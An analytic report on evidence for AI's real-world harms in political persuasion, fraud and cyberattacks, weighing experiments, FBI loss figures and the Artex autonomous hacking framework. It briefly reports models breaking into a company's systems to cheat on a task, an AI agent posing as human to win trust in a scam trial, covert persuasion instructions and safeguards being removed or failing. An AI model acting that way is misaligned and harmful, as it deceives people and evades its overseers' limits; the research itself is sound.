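An unflagged *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination reached more than 50 million Facebook users. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, reports that the article got more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined. Even if each view of a flagged post did twice as much damage as a view of the article, the article would have done more than three times as much damage as all the flagged posts together.

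In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen vaccine-sceptical content. The estimate requires further assumptions because the experiments measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than actual vaccinations. People scrolling through Facebook may also pay less attention than people in an experiment, and those who saw the most sceptical content may already have decided against the vaccine.

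For AI, an assessor should multiply exposure by the difference between an AI-made item and whatever the same people would otherwise have seen.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is a rare test of this method. Covert instructions caused an additional 51% of people to have a persuasive conversation, and one open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Multiplying the two predicts an average effect of 0.18, but the researchers measured 0.034. The prediction is about five times the measured effect because a passing mention of basic income is not the same exposure as a conversation about it. The method works only if the experiment reproduces what people encounter, including how closely they attend to it.

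Exposure is also hard to measure because a small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. Velez and colleagues infer that conversations about elections or voting are rare from Anthropic figures showing that they made up only 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. At that rate, if political conversations were spread evenly, about a third of such users would have at least one in that time. The real share is probably lower because the same politically engaged people keep raising the subject, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

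### Overblown fears or slow effects?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful, and most people read few of them, so producing more would make little difference. Propagandists could already write convincing stories without AI, and there was little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals would make them much more persuasive.

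Later evidence mostly supports them on written articles and tailoring. DCWeekly published more articles, but they were no more persuasive, and tailoring added only 0.4 points in the *Science* experiments. Their argument applies less well to conversations. GPT-4o was about 3 points more persuasive in a conversation than in a written message, and the later study found that AI could be more persuasive than expert humans. In a September 2026 article, Simon called AI a "worryingly-good persuader" but still advised against panic. The argument against panic now depends more on persuasive conversations being rare than on their effects being small.

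In The Texas Tribune, the political scientist Ernesto Calvo predicts that AI-made videos and images will gradually make voters care less about accuracy. If this happened to everyone, an experiment comparing treated and control groups would not detect it, because both groups would change together.

Jason Ross Arnold, another political scientist, told VCU News that chatbots reinforce what users already believe. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against people's views, so their experiment could not test his claim. Reinforcement could also leave average opinion unchanged while making both sides more certain.

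Repetition is a third possible route. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* builds on the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before. Propagandists already post the same message from many accounts, and AI can reword it each time.

Whether small effects add up depends on how they fade. If a chatbot shifts someone's opinion by 10 points once a month, and 40% of any shift survives each further month, the total is 10 + 4 + 1.6 and so on, which never exceeds 17 points. If each conversation instead leaves 1.9 points that never fade, the amount that remained at the follow-up in the 2026 study, a year of monthly conversations would leave about 23 points, and the total would keep growing with further conversations.

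Both assumptions may be wrong. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, about 1% would remain after five months, but about 15% of AI's effect remained in the 2026 study. That study does not show that the remainder is permanent, or that a second conversation would have as much effect as the first. In the covert experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear sign of a growing effect, although participants encountered the argument only two or three times on average.

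The lack of visible harm from AI in the 2024 US election is consistent with both views. Experts told PolitiFact that safeguards and legislation had limited the harm. OpenAI, for example, had banned political campaigns from using its services. If these measures worked, the 2024 election is weak evidence about elections with fewer restrictions.

### The weakest link

The table applies the six tests from the section on Hill's viewpoints to the claim that AI has already changed many people's political beliefs or votes through deception.

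| Test | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Temporality | The date when DCWeekly adopted AI is clear, but nobody measured its readers' beliefs before and after |
| Strength | Large for an open conversation, small for covert argument in ordinary use |
| Consistency | Many experiments find that AI persuades, but nearly all paid people to receive the message |
| Gradient | In the covert experiment, people with more predicted openings met the argument more often but did not change their views more |
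| Coherence | Campaigns and propagandists have adopted AI, but there is little evidence that their audiences changed their minds |
| Experiment | Random assignment shows that chatbots can change opinions, but nobody has removed AI from a real campaign and measured the result |

Researchers have the weakest evidence for the step from publishing AI-made material to changing the minds of people who come across it in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues tested this step for one chatbot and one issue. For propaganda sites and political advertising, researchers know something about output or spending, but very little about the effect on the audience.

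An advertising platform could test whether AI makes political adverts more persuasive by working with a campaign that had made one version of an advert with AI and another without. It would show each version to a random half of the audience and survey both halves several weeks later. The comparison would account for inattention, the fading of the advert's effect over time, and the adverts that the campaign would have run anyway.

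Such a study would need survey answers from more than 50,000 people in each half to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in a candidate's support. Without studies of that size, AI could change the result of a close election and researchers might never detect it.

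## Fraud and scams

Fraud is easier to measure than political persuasion in one respect, because victims lose a definite sum of money and some report it. Researchers have also interviewed people inside the organisations that run scams. But no study follows a scam from the use of AI to the stolen money, so an assessor has to piece together the steps from studies of different kinds of fraud.

### A trial of scam-like friendship

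In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues divide the scam into three stages. Low-level workers message many strangers and pick out the promising ones (the "Hook"), then build trust with them (the "Line"). Senior staff then take over to extract the money (the "Sinker").

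To compare AI with people at the Line stage, the researchers recruited volunteers mainly from a university community. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, believing both were human. One was an AI agent that imitated human texting, with short messages, typing delays and occasional typos. The other was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

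On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described its companionship as "almost addictive".

The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. An exact test for paired answers gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people agreed to both requests. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were also weaker competition than real scammers, who have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota.

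More importantly, installing a free app costs nothing, so the trial can't show how many volunteers would have sent money, or how many would have stopped when a bank or relative questioned the payment. It also leaves out the Hook, because the researchers told volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while a real target can ignore the first message.

Suppose 20% of the people who trust a human scammer go on to pay, but only 5% of the additional people who trust an AI do. Out of 100 targets, 18 would trust the human scammer and 3.6 would pay. The AI would win the trust of the same 18 and another 28, and 1.4 of those 28 would pay. The number of people who trust the scammer would be more than two and a half times as high, but the number of victims would rise by only 39%, from 3.6 to 5.

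### Advice or labour?

A study by the UK government's AI Security Institute found less alarming evidence of what models add. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Each test used a sequence of 12 prompts, from planning the crime to carrying it out on a larger scale. Another model graded the answers on a six-point scale the researchers had developed with law enforcement and policy experts.

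For practical usefulness, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately. But a criminal can choose the most helpful model, and the two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed gave such material in 22.5% of their answers. The researchers tried only simple ways of getting round safeguards, and relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find instead of running a comparison group. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

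Mai and colleagues' results are compatible with the WhatsApp trial's because the two groups measured different kinds of help. Mai and colleagues tested whether models give useful instructions. An established gang hardly needs these, because scam compounds, the guarded sites where gangs house and control their workers, already provide scripts and training. The WhatsApp agent instead supplied labour by carrying on a week of attentive conversation.

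Safeguards also have less to detect in such a conversation. When Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial safety filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues, the filters flagged some harmless remarks but never detected the scam. One of the filters caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain obvious threats.

Research on phishing emails also suggests that much of AI's value lies in saving labour. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. Of those who received personalised emails from an AI system, 54% clicked a link, the same share as for emails from human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so the true difference between AI and the experts could be almost 30 percentage points in either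 direction.

A larger experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, found that personalised AI emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The result was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, so the gain seems to come from personalisation, which AI makes cheap. A scammer who could previously afford only generic emails may deceive a larger share of recipients, while one who already employed skilled writers mainly saves on wages. Neither experiment measured financial losses.

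### How scammers use AI

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them victims of human trafficking, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

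Scam workers mainly used AI to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described attempts to automate the work, such as having one worker use AI to hold several conversations at once. No interviewee reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that using trafficked workers still cost less than paying an AI company to generate the messages, and that managers would not trust AI with the Sinker stage.

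These interviews are unusually direct evidence of exposure. But the researchers found many of the interviewees through charities and survivor networks, and 34 people cannot represent hundreds of compounds. The interviews also don't show what the compounds would have earned without ChatGPT. Workers had scripts before it existed, so when scammer and target shared a language, AI may have made adequate messages smoother. Its effect could be larger where it lets workers write in a language they don't know, such as Arabic or Portuguese.

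For email, the best evidence on the adoption of LLMs comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). They analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted or malicious emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody could know for certain who or what had written each email, so they assumed that people had written all those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any of these earlier emails that a detector flagged as LLM-generated therefore counted as false positives.

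The researchers ran three detectors on the whole collection and also tested them on emails they had generated with AI. All three showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, the researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

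This method works only if the false positive rate stays constant. If people's own writing has become more like a chatbot's since 2022, the detectors will now flag more human-written emails. The method could also undercount AI-written emails, because the collection leaves out any that got past Barracuda's filters.

The 51% is a share of messages, not of criminals or losses. Hao and colleagues found that attackers used AI to produce many versions of the same email, so a few busy spammers could account for much of that share. Attackers also used AI to improve their grammar and make their emails more formal. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that the AI-written emails conveyed no more urgency than the others, which suggests that attackers were refining their messages rather than changing their tactics. Much of the AI-assisted spam may have replaced emails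 that attackers would otherwise have sent in worse English.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related losses

Victims of internet crime in the United States can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints related to AI. There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported in total.

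A complaint belongs in this category if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints where appropriate, but the definition does not require proof that the criminal used AI. A complaint from someone who lost money to a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI would therefore count, even if the criminals used no AI. The iTnews article *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* nevertheless described the investment losses in this category as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

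The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. This difference varies by type of crime, so it may not mean that AI makes fraud more profitable.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
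| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| All types | 22,364 | $40,000 | $21,000 |

Victims who mentioned AI lost more on average than other victims, but the type of crime confounds this comparison. The gap arises largely because investment fraud, where losses are high, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. In romance and technical support scams, victims who mentioned AI lost less on average than other victims.

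SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, calls the $893 million "a floor", presumably because many victims never learn that a scammer used AI. This is probably common. If AI wrote 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, and these succeeded as often as the rest, about 3,500 of the 24,768 complaints about this crime would have involved AI, but only 135 mentioned it.

But AI may have caused less than $893 million in losses, because some victims wrongly believe that the scammer used AI, and others would have lost their money without it. If 80% of the $893 million and 20% of the remaining $20 billion involved AI, then AI was involved in $4.7 billion of losses. If victims would have lost three-quarters of this anyway, AI caused about $1.2 billion. If instead only 50% of the $893 million and 5% of the rest involved AI, and victims would still have lost three-quarters of the total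 anyway, AI caused about $360 million. The FBI's figure lies between these two results, and nobody has measured any of the three percentages assumed here.

The FBI notes that AI-related complaints account for only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and infers from this that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Many probably don't, but the gap isn't evidence of that, because it would be just as wide if AI had played no part in the other losses.

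### Total losses were already rising

If AI has greatly increased fraud, total losses should have grown faster after criminals began using it. Reported losses have grown a lot since ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, but they were growing faster before then.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth over the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
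| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

An estimate of AI's effect from these totals depends almost entirely on how the analyst extends the earlier trend. Between 2020 and 2022, losses rose by about $3 billion a year. If they had kept rising by that amount, they would have reached $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion less than the actual figure. But if they had kept growing at the 57% a year they averaged over the same period, they would have reached about $40 billion, and an analyst could conclude that AI had halved fraud losses. Three years of data before the release are too few to show which trend is right.

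Other sources don't settle the question. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, investment scams were also the costliest category in the 2025 figures of the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, at $7.9 billion. The FBI's figure was $8.6 billion, but the similarity is weak evidence because some victims may have reported to both agencies. In the UK, romance fraud costs £106 million a year, according to police figures that Mai and colleagues cite, but one year's total cannot show whether AI has changed the losses.

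### Cryptocurrency, compounds, payments and reporting

Cryptocurrency is a rival explanation for the rise. Complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion of the FBI's total for 2025, or 54%, and for roughly half of the increase since 2024. Scammers can use it to receive large sums from abroad without a bank questioning the payment. But the two explanations overlap, since 74% of AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency. If those scams needed both, adding the attributable fractions for AI and cryptocurrency would count the same losses twice.

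The growth of scam compounds is another possible cause. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in four countries, and one division they examined had about 300 staff. A syndicate that doubles its workforce can contact twice as many people, with or without AI. Workforce size would also be a confounder if the syndicates with enough money to expand are the first to hire AI specialists.

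Faster payments can increase losses even if the number of scams stays the same, because banks have less time to stop the transfers. In 2025, the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58%. If instant transfers had cut that share to 40%, victims in those cases would have lost another $213 million.

Changes in reporting can be even larger. In 2023, people aged 60 and over made about 1% of phishing complaints to the FBI. By 2025 they made 25%, although total phishing complaints had fallen by more than a third. This more likely reflects a change in how many complainants gave their age, which is optional, or in how the FBI sorted complaints, than such a drastic change in scammers' targets in two years.

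Unreported losses make the totals still less reliable. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates that the true cost is more than $500 billion a year. If both figures describe the same group of victims, only about 3.2% of losses are reported. If that share rose to 4%, the recorded total would increase by about a quarter without any additional fraud.

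Comparing types of crime avoids some of these problems, because a general rise in reporting should affect every type. Cheque and card fraud can serve as a rough negative control, since much of it doesn't require persuasive text.

| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | AI-related share of 2025 losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% | 7.3% |
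| Cheque and card fraud | $0.17 billion | $0.28 billion | +63% | 0.6% |
| Romance and similar scams | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% | 1.0% |

Investment fraud grew fastest and has the highest share of AI-related losses, as we would expect if AI is driving the increase. But cheque and card fraud grew faster than romance scams, even though victims hardly ever linked it to AI. In January 2025 the FBI warned about the theft of cheques from the post, which does not require AI.

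The figures for business email compromise are more informative, because Hao and colleagues measured AI use in these emails without relying on victims. Losses rose by only 3% in two years while criminals were adopting AI. AI may still have had a large effect if companies improved their defences at the same time, but these figures don't show one.

### Tracing a vendor's growth figure

Security companies often publish much more dramatic numbers. In 2023, Tech Monitor reported that one company, Zscaler, put the rise in phishing over the previous year at 50%, while another put it as high as 800%. From the same starting point, an 800% rise would mean six times as many attempts as a 50% rise. The article quoted the head of a start-up that advises on AI threats, who thought the increase was connected to generative AI.

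ChatGPT cannot have been the main cause of either increase, because "the previous year" was 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. Even for a later year, an assessor would need to know what the company had counted. A company may block 50% more phishing emails because it has 50% more customers, or because its filter catches more of the same emails. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, although people may have stopped reporting emails that cost them nothing.

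Figures from vendors can still be useful. Barracuda sells protection against malicious email, but it gave university researchers enough data to estimate error rates and publish their method. Other researchers can check the result, a share of emails at a stated date, which they could not do if the vendor had published only a percentage increase.

### From AI-assisted attempts to added losses

The six tests can now be applied to the claim that AI has substantially increased the money lost to fraud.

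| Test | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Temporality | Criminals have adopted AI since 2022, but losses were growing at a faster rate before then |
| Strength | AI won more trust than people did in one small trial, but nobody has compared money lost with and without it |
| Consistency | Interviews and email detectors both show that criminals use AI to polish text, but studies of losses rely on victims' reports |
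| Gradient | Investment fraud fits the claim, while cheque and card fraud does not |
| Coherence | Scam compounds use AI every day, but still depend on trafficked workers |
| Experiment | Nobody has measured a scam operation's takings before and after it lost access to AI |

The evidence is weakest on whether AI-assisted scam attempts cause additional losses. Researchers have good reason to think that AI can gain people's trust and that scammers use it widely, but they don't know how much less money victims would have lost without it.

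If records seized from scam compounds showed when each team of workers began using ChatGPT, investigators could compare that team's takings with those of similar teams that had not yet started, as in the imitation trial of fraud gangs described earlier. Teams that adopted AI to work in a new language would be particularly informative, because scripts in the old language could not have reached the same victims.

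Some of the extra money a team takes in could be money that other scam compounds would otherwise have taken, so investigators would also need payment records from the victims' banks to check whether total losses had risen.

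## Cyberattacks

Investigators rarely know when a fraud gang started using AI, but the date is much clearer for one recent wave of cyberattacks. A free program that lets a language model run most of a break-in appeared in the summer of 2026, and by October Japanese companies were reporting data breaches at nearly eight times the spring rate. This timing is consistent with AI having caused the rise, but so far almost none of the breach data records whether the attackers used AI.

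There is little doubt that AI can carry out or assist cyberattacks. In the OpenAI test described at the start, models broke into another company's systems to cheat on a task. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some real AI-assisted intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours.

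### What criminals wrote on forums before the summer

The data in the largest study of adoption end just before this wave. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas searched a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write software from plain-language requests). They kept whole threads, which gave them 97,895 that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

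A program then grouped the threads by topic, and the researchers picked out 11 topics related to AI. They never counted more than 100 threads in a month within these topics. This count is probably too low, because the program failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

Two people also read and labeled 3,203 threads. Of these, 600 came from random samples, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as discussions of coding or hacking with AI. The random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common, but the model had left them out because its instructions were about coding. If the researchers had relied only on the model's selection, they would have badly misjudged what criminals do with AI. An assessor who searches only for the misuse they fear can make the same mistake.

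Hughes and colleagues found that criminals used AI mostly in schemes that were already highly automated, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search rankings, and in some romance scams. Skilled programmers used it to check for errors and look up code. Beginners gained little, because cybercrime forums already offered ready-made attack scripts. Sellers advertised chatbots without safeguards, and many users asked for free access. Hardly anyone described using one successfully.

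These findings describe what people post, which can be misleading because people have good reason to keep a profitable new method quiet, and those who boast of one may never have used it. The study also leaves out organised crime groups and governments, which often carry out the most serious attacks. In The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne attributes most nationally significant incidents in the UK to hostile foreign governments.

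The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which raised the number of threads to 175,290. If they searched in the same way, about 11,000 matching threads began each month in 2026, compared with about 2,600 a month before. The increase may reflect growing interest in AI, but the collection may have expanded, and the search words included "model" and "prompt", which also match posts about other things. The data stop at about the time the new program appeared, so the study is not evidence against later reports of a rise.

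### A rise in AI-assisted attacks, or in attacks?

Artex is a program that connects to a language model of the user's choice and directs it through the stages of a break-in, from exploring the target to copying its data. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing. The FBI says it was released in July 2026 and that criminals were using it by August.

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving Artex or similar programs, which the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks. The NCSC named five other such programs but did not publish a count of the attacks.

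This statement is about exposure, and total attacks might have stayed the same if criminals were replacing older tools. Hardly anyone could have used Artex before July, so even modest use by September would be a marked rise. Three weeks earlier, British officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers were using AI mainly against old flaws. Alternatively, the NCSC may have recognised the rise only in hindsight.

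British totals were volatile even before these programs existed. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports 204 such attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. A doubling in the autumn of 2026 would therefore have had a precedent.

Japan has better figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 reports of unauthorised access for 1 to 16 October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the September figure. The October count covers only 16 days, so the comparison has to use daily rates.

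| Comparison period | Reports | Reports per day | October rate divided by this rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 | 15 |
| April to June 2026 | Fewer than 200 a month | Fewer than 6.7 | At least 7.8 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 | – |

The reporting rate was at least 7.8 times the spring rate, but an analyst could get a ratio of 5 or 15 by choosing a different baseline. At the spring rate, the Commission would have received at most 107 reports in those 16 days, so at least 723 of the 830 reports need some other explanation.

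### Investigating the Japanese outbreak

The steps epidemiologists use to investigate an outbreak of illness also work for breaches. Epidemiologists first check that the increase in illness is real. They define what counts as a case, plot the cases by the date each illness began, and look for something the patients shared, such as a meal or a water supply.

One attack on a shared supplier can lead to many reports, just as one shared meal can make many people ill. If criminals break into a company that sends emails or stores data for hundreds of others, each customer may have to file its own report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes an attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, that affected about 2,200 companies. If each had reported separately, the attack would have produced more reports than the Commission received between April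 and mid-October. It came too late to explain the October figure, but an earlier attack affecting about 720 of a supplier's customers would have been enough.

This possibility makes the rate ratio much less impressive, because a supplier breach in October but not in the spring could account for it just by multiplying the number of reports by 7.8. The reports would also not be independent, so a confidence interval that treats them as 830 separate events would be far too narrow.

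Investigators should therefore group the reports by supplier and count each break-in once. A survey by MM Research Institute, reported by Jiji Press, suggests that this would make the rise smaller but not eliminate it. Breaches at providers of cloud services to businesses stayed below 10 a month until the summer, began to surge in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. (The 237 can't be compared with the Commission's 830, because the survey evidently counts breaches differently.) A supplier breach also explains why one attack led to so many reports, but not how the attackers got in. They may have used AI, and the FBI warns that Artex is good at finding weaknesses in partner and supplier systems that get little attention.

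A change in reporting rules could suddenly raise the count. Companies already had to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, and neither Nippon.com nor Xinhua mentions a new rule in October. But October's figures were the first preliminary ones the Commission had released, so officials may have had time to remove duplicates and false alarms from the spring figures but not from October's. The data exclude financial and telecommunications companies, so the figures can't show whether those sectors had the same increase.

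A newly discovered flaw in widely used software could also expose many companies at once. Horne said the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month. In The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, attributes the growing number of discoveries partly to skilled people using AI. So AI might have helped someone find a new flaw even if criminals exploited it by hand. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses in the attacks it had seen were new, which counts against this explanation in the UK. Japanese investigators would have to check what software the victims had in common.

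Heightened attention is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, reports that by 12 October Japan's ruling party was talking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". Managers who heard this may have told their staff to search old records, and some would have found break-ins from months before. If so, a chart of reports by date of break-in would be much flatter than one by date of discovery.

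The largest breaches suggest that news coverage does not fully explain the increase in reports, because coverage should mainly increase reports of small breaches that companies would otherwise have missed or ignored. Six breaches since April had each exposed the data of more than 10 million people, and companies reported four of them in the first 16 days of October. If such breaches occurred independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least four of the six falling in those 16 days would be about 1 in 1,800. But this argument rests on six events, and some may have had a common source.

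Attention can also lead people to blame AI for unrelated events. The FBI issued its notice about Artex on 13 November, just as Microsoft's services, air traffic and then several banks suffered disruptions. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had linked none of these outages to Artex. In the same week, hackers used a flaw in one supplier, Optimizely, to insert malicious code into the websites of at least 178 organisations. An automatic search for news about AI and cyberattacks that week could easily have recorded the outages and the Optimizely attack as AI incidents.

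News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that foreign hackers used to avoid Japanese companies because of the language, and that AI has removed this obstacle. If this is right, breaches should have risen more in Japan than in English-speaking countries, and attacks that deceive employees should have risen more than attacks on software, where language matters less. The British statement doesn't include the numbers needed for the first comparison, and the Japanese figures don't separate the two kinds of attack.

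### Testing the timing

The dates allow a check on whether Artex, or the cheap models that run it, could have started the rise.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | The developer releases Artex; Japan's monthly breach reports pass 200 |
| August | Earliest criminal use of Artex that the FBI mentions |
| September | The rise reported by the NCSC begins; Japan records 303 breaches |
| 1–16 October | Japan records 830 breaches |
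| 8 October | The developer withdraws Artex |
| Early November | Researchers find more than 1,600 copies of Artex exposed on the internet |

The October jump came at a plausible time for Artex to be the cause, since criminals would have needed some weeks to learn the program. But Japan's reports were already rising in July, before the FBI's earliest date for criminal use, so something other than Artex, possibly another AI program, must explain at least the start of the increase. Artex's release date is also uncertain, because *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August.

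The later spread of Artex fits less well. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count from The Hacker News, a security news site, of 8,427 exposed Artex control panels between June and late November. About 90% of these copies (7,596) first appeared after the developer withdrew the program on 8 October, when the Japanese surge was already under way. If each copy did the same amount of damage, breaches should have multiplied again by November. But many of the later copies probably belong to security researchers who installed Artex after reading about it, and a few skilled groups may account for most of the attacks.

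Cheap downloadable models alone can't explain the timing. The FBI reports that attackers mostly ran Artex with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because they were capable, cheap and had no apparent safeguards against requests that looked like security testing. DeepSeek had offered a downloadable reasoning model since January 2025, but Japan averaged only about 105 breach reports a month in the year from April 2025. Either newer models became capable enough in 2026, or Artex supplied something the models lacked.

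Researchers could separate these two explanations by running Artex with models released at different times on the same practice network, then having testers use the newest model without Artex. If older models succeeded with Artex, the program would be the more likely reason for the timing. If only the newest model succeeded, with or without Artex, improvements in the models would be the more likely reason. The answer affects policy because restricting one program does little if the next model can succeed without it.

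### What investigators saw that points to AI

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against governments, police and other critical sectors. (The Trump administration has ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title is not a claim about how capable the AI was.) The warning lists three common signs that attackers are using AI: they make decisions faster than people can, quickly rework failed requests, and immediately use any passwords they find. Some attackers also left the name "artex" in their network traffic or file names.

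Some of these signs are stronger evidence of AI use than others. Speed alone is weak evidence because ordinary programs have sent rapid requests for decades. A program that revises each failed request in response to the error it received is harder to explain without AI. Finding the name "artex" is strong evidence, but its absence means little because a careful attacker would remove it.

The NCSC describes these programs as noisy and easy to detect. Defenders may therefore notice a larger share of AI-run attacks than of quiet attacks by people, which would make AI's share of known attacks higher than its share of all attacks. An attacker who only asks a chatbot for help with a script would leave none of these signs, which would lead defenders to undercount attacks that used AI.

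Investigators have also examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled. These copies are much better evidence than inferences from network traffic because they link AI to particular attackers. The FBI names two campaigns involving Artex. In one, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The other affected customers of ConnectWise, which provides backup services.

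The evidence on how many cyberattacks involve AI is much weaker. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies attacked. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. In Japan, Nippon.com reports only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI.

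### What company records establish

Investigators can avoid much of this guesswork if they have an AI company's logs. Hughes and colleagues discuss a campaign, reported by Anthropic, in which a cyber-espionage group used the company's coding assistant to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale. Records of such a campaign can show what the attackers asked for, which commands the model issued and what those commands returned. The company can also separate the steps the model took by itself from those that people directed.

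The records don't show what the group would have done without the model. The group was using tools that work without AI, and as a spy group it may have had staff who could run them. Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal of Anthropic's account that points to a high failure rate.

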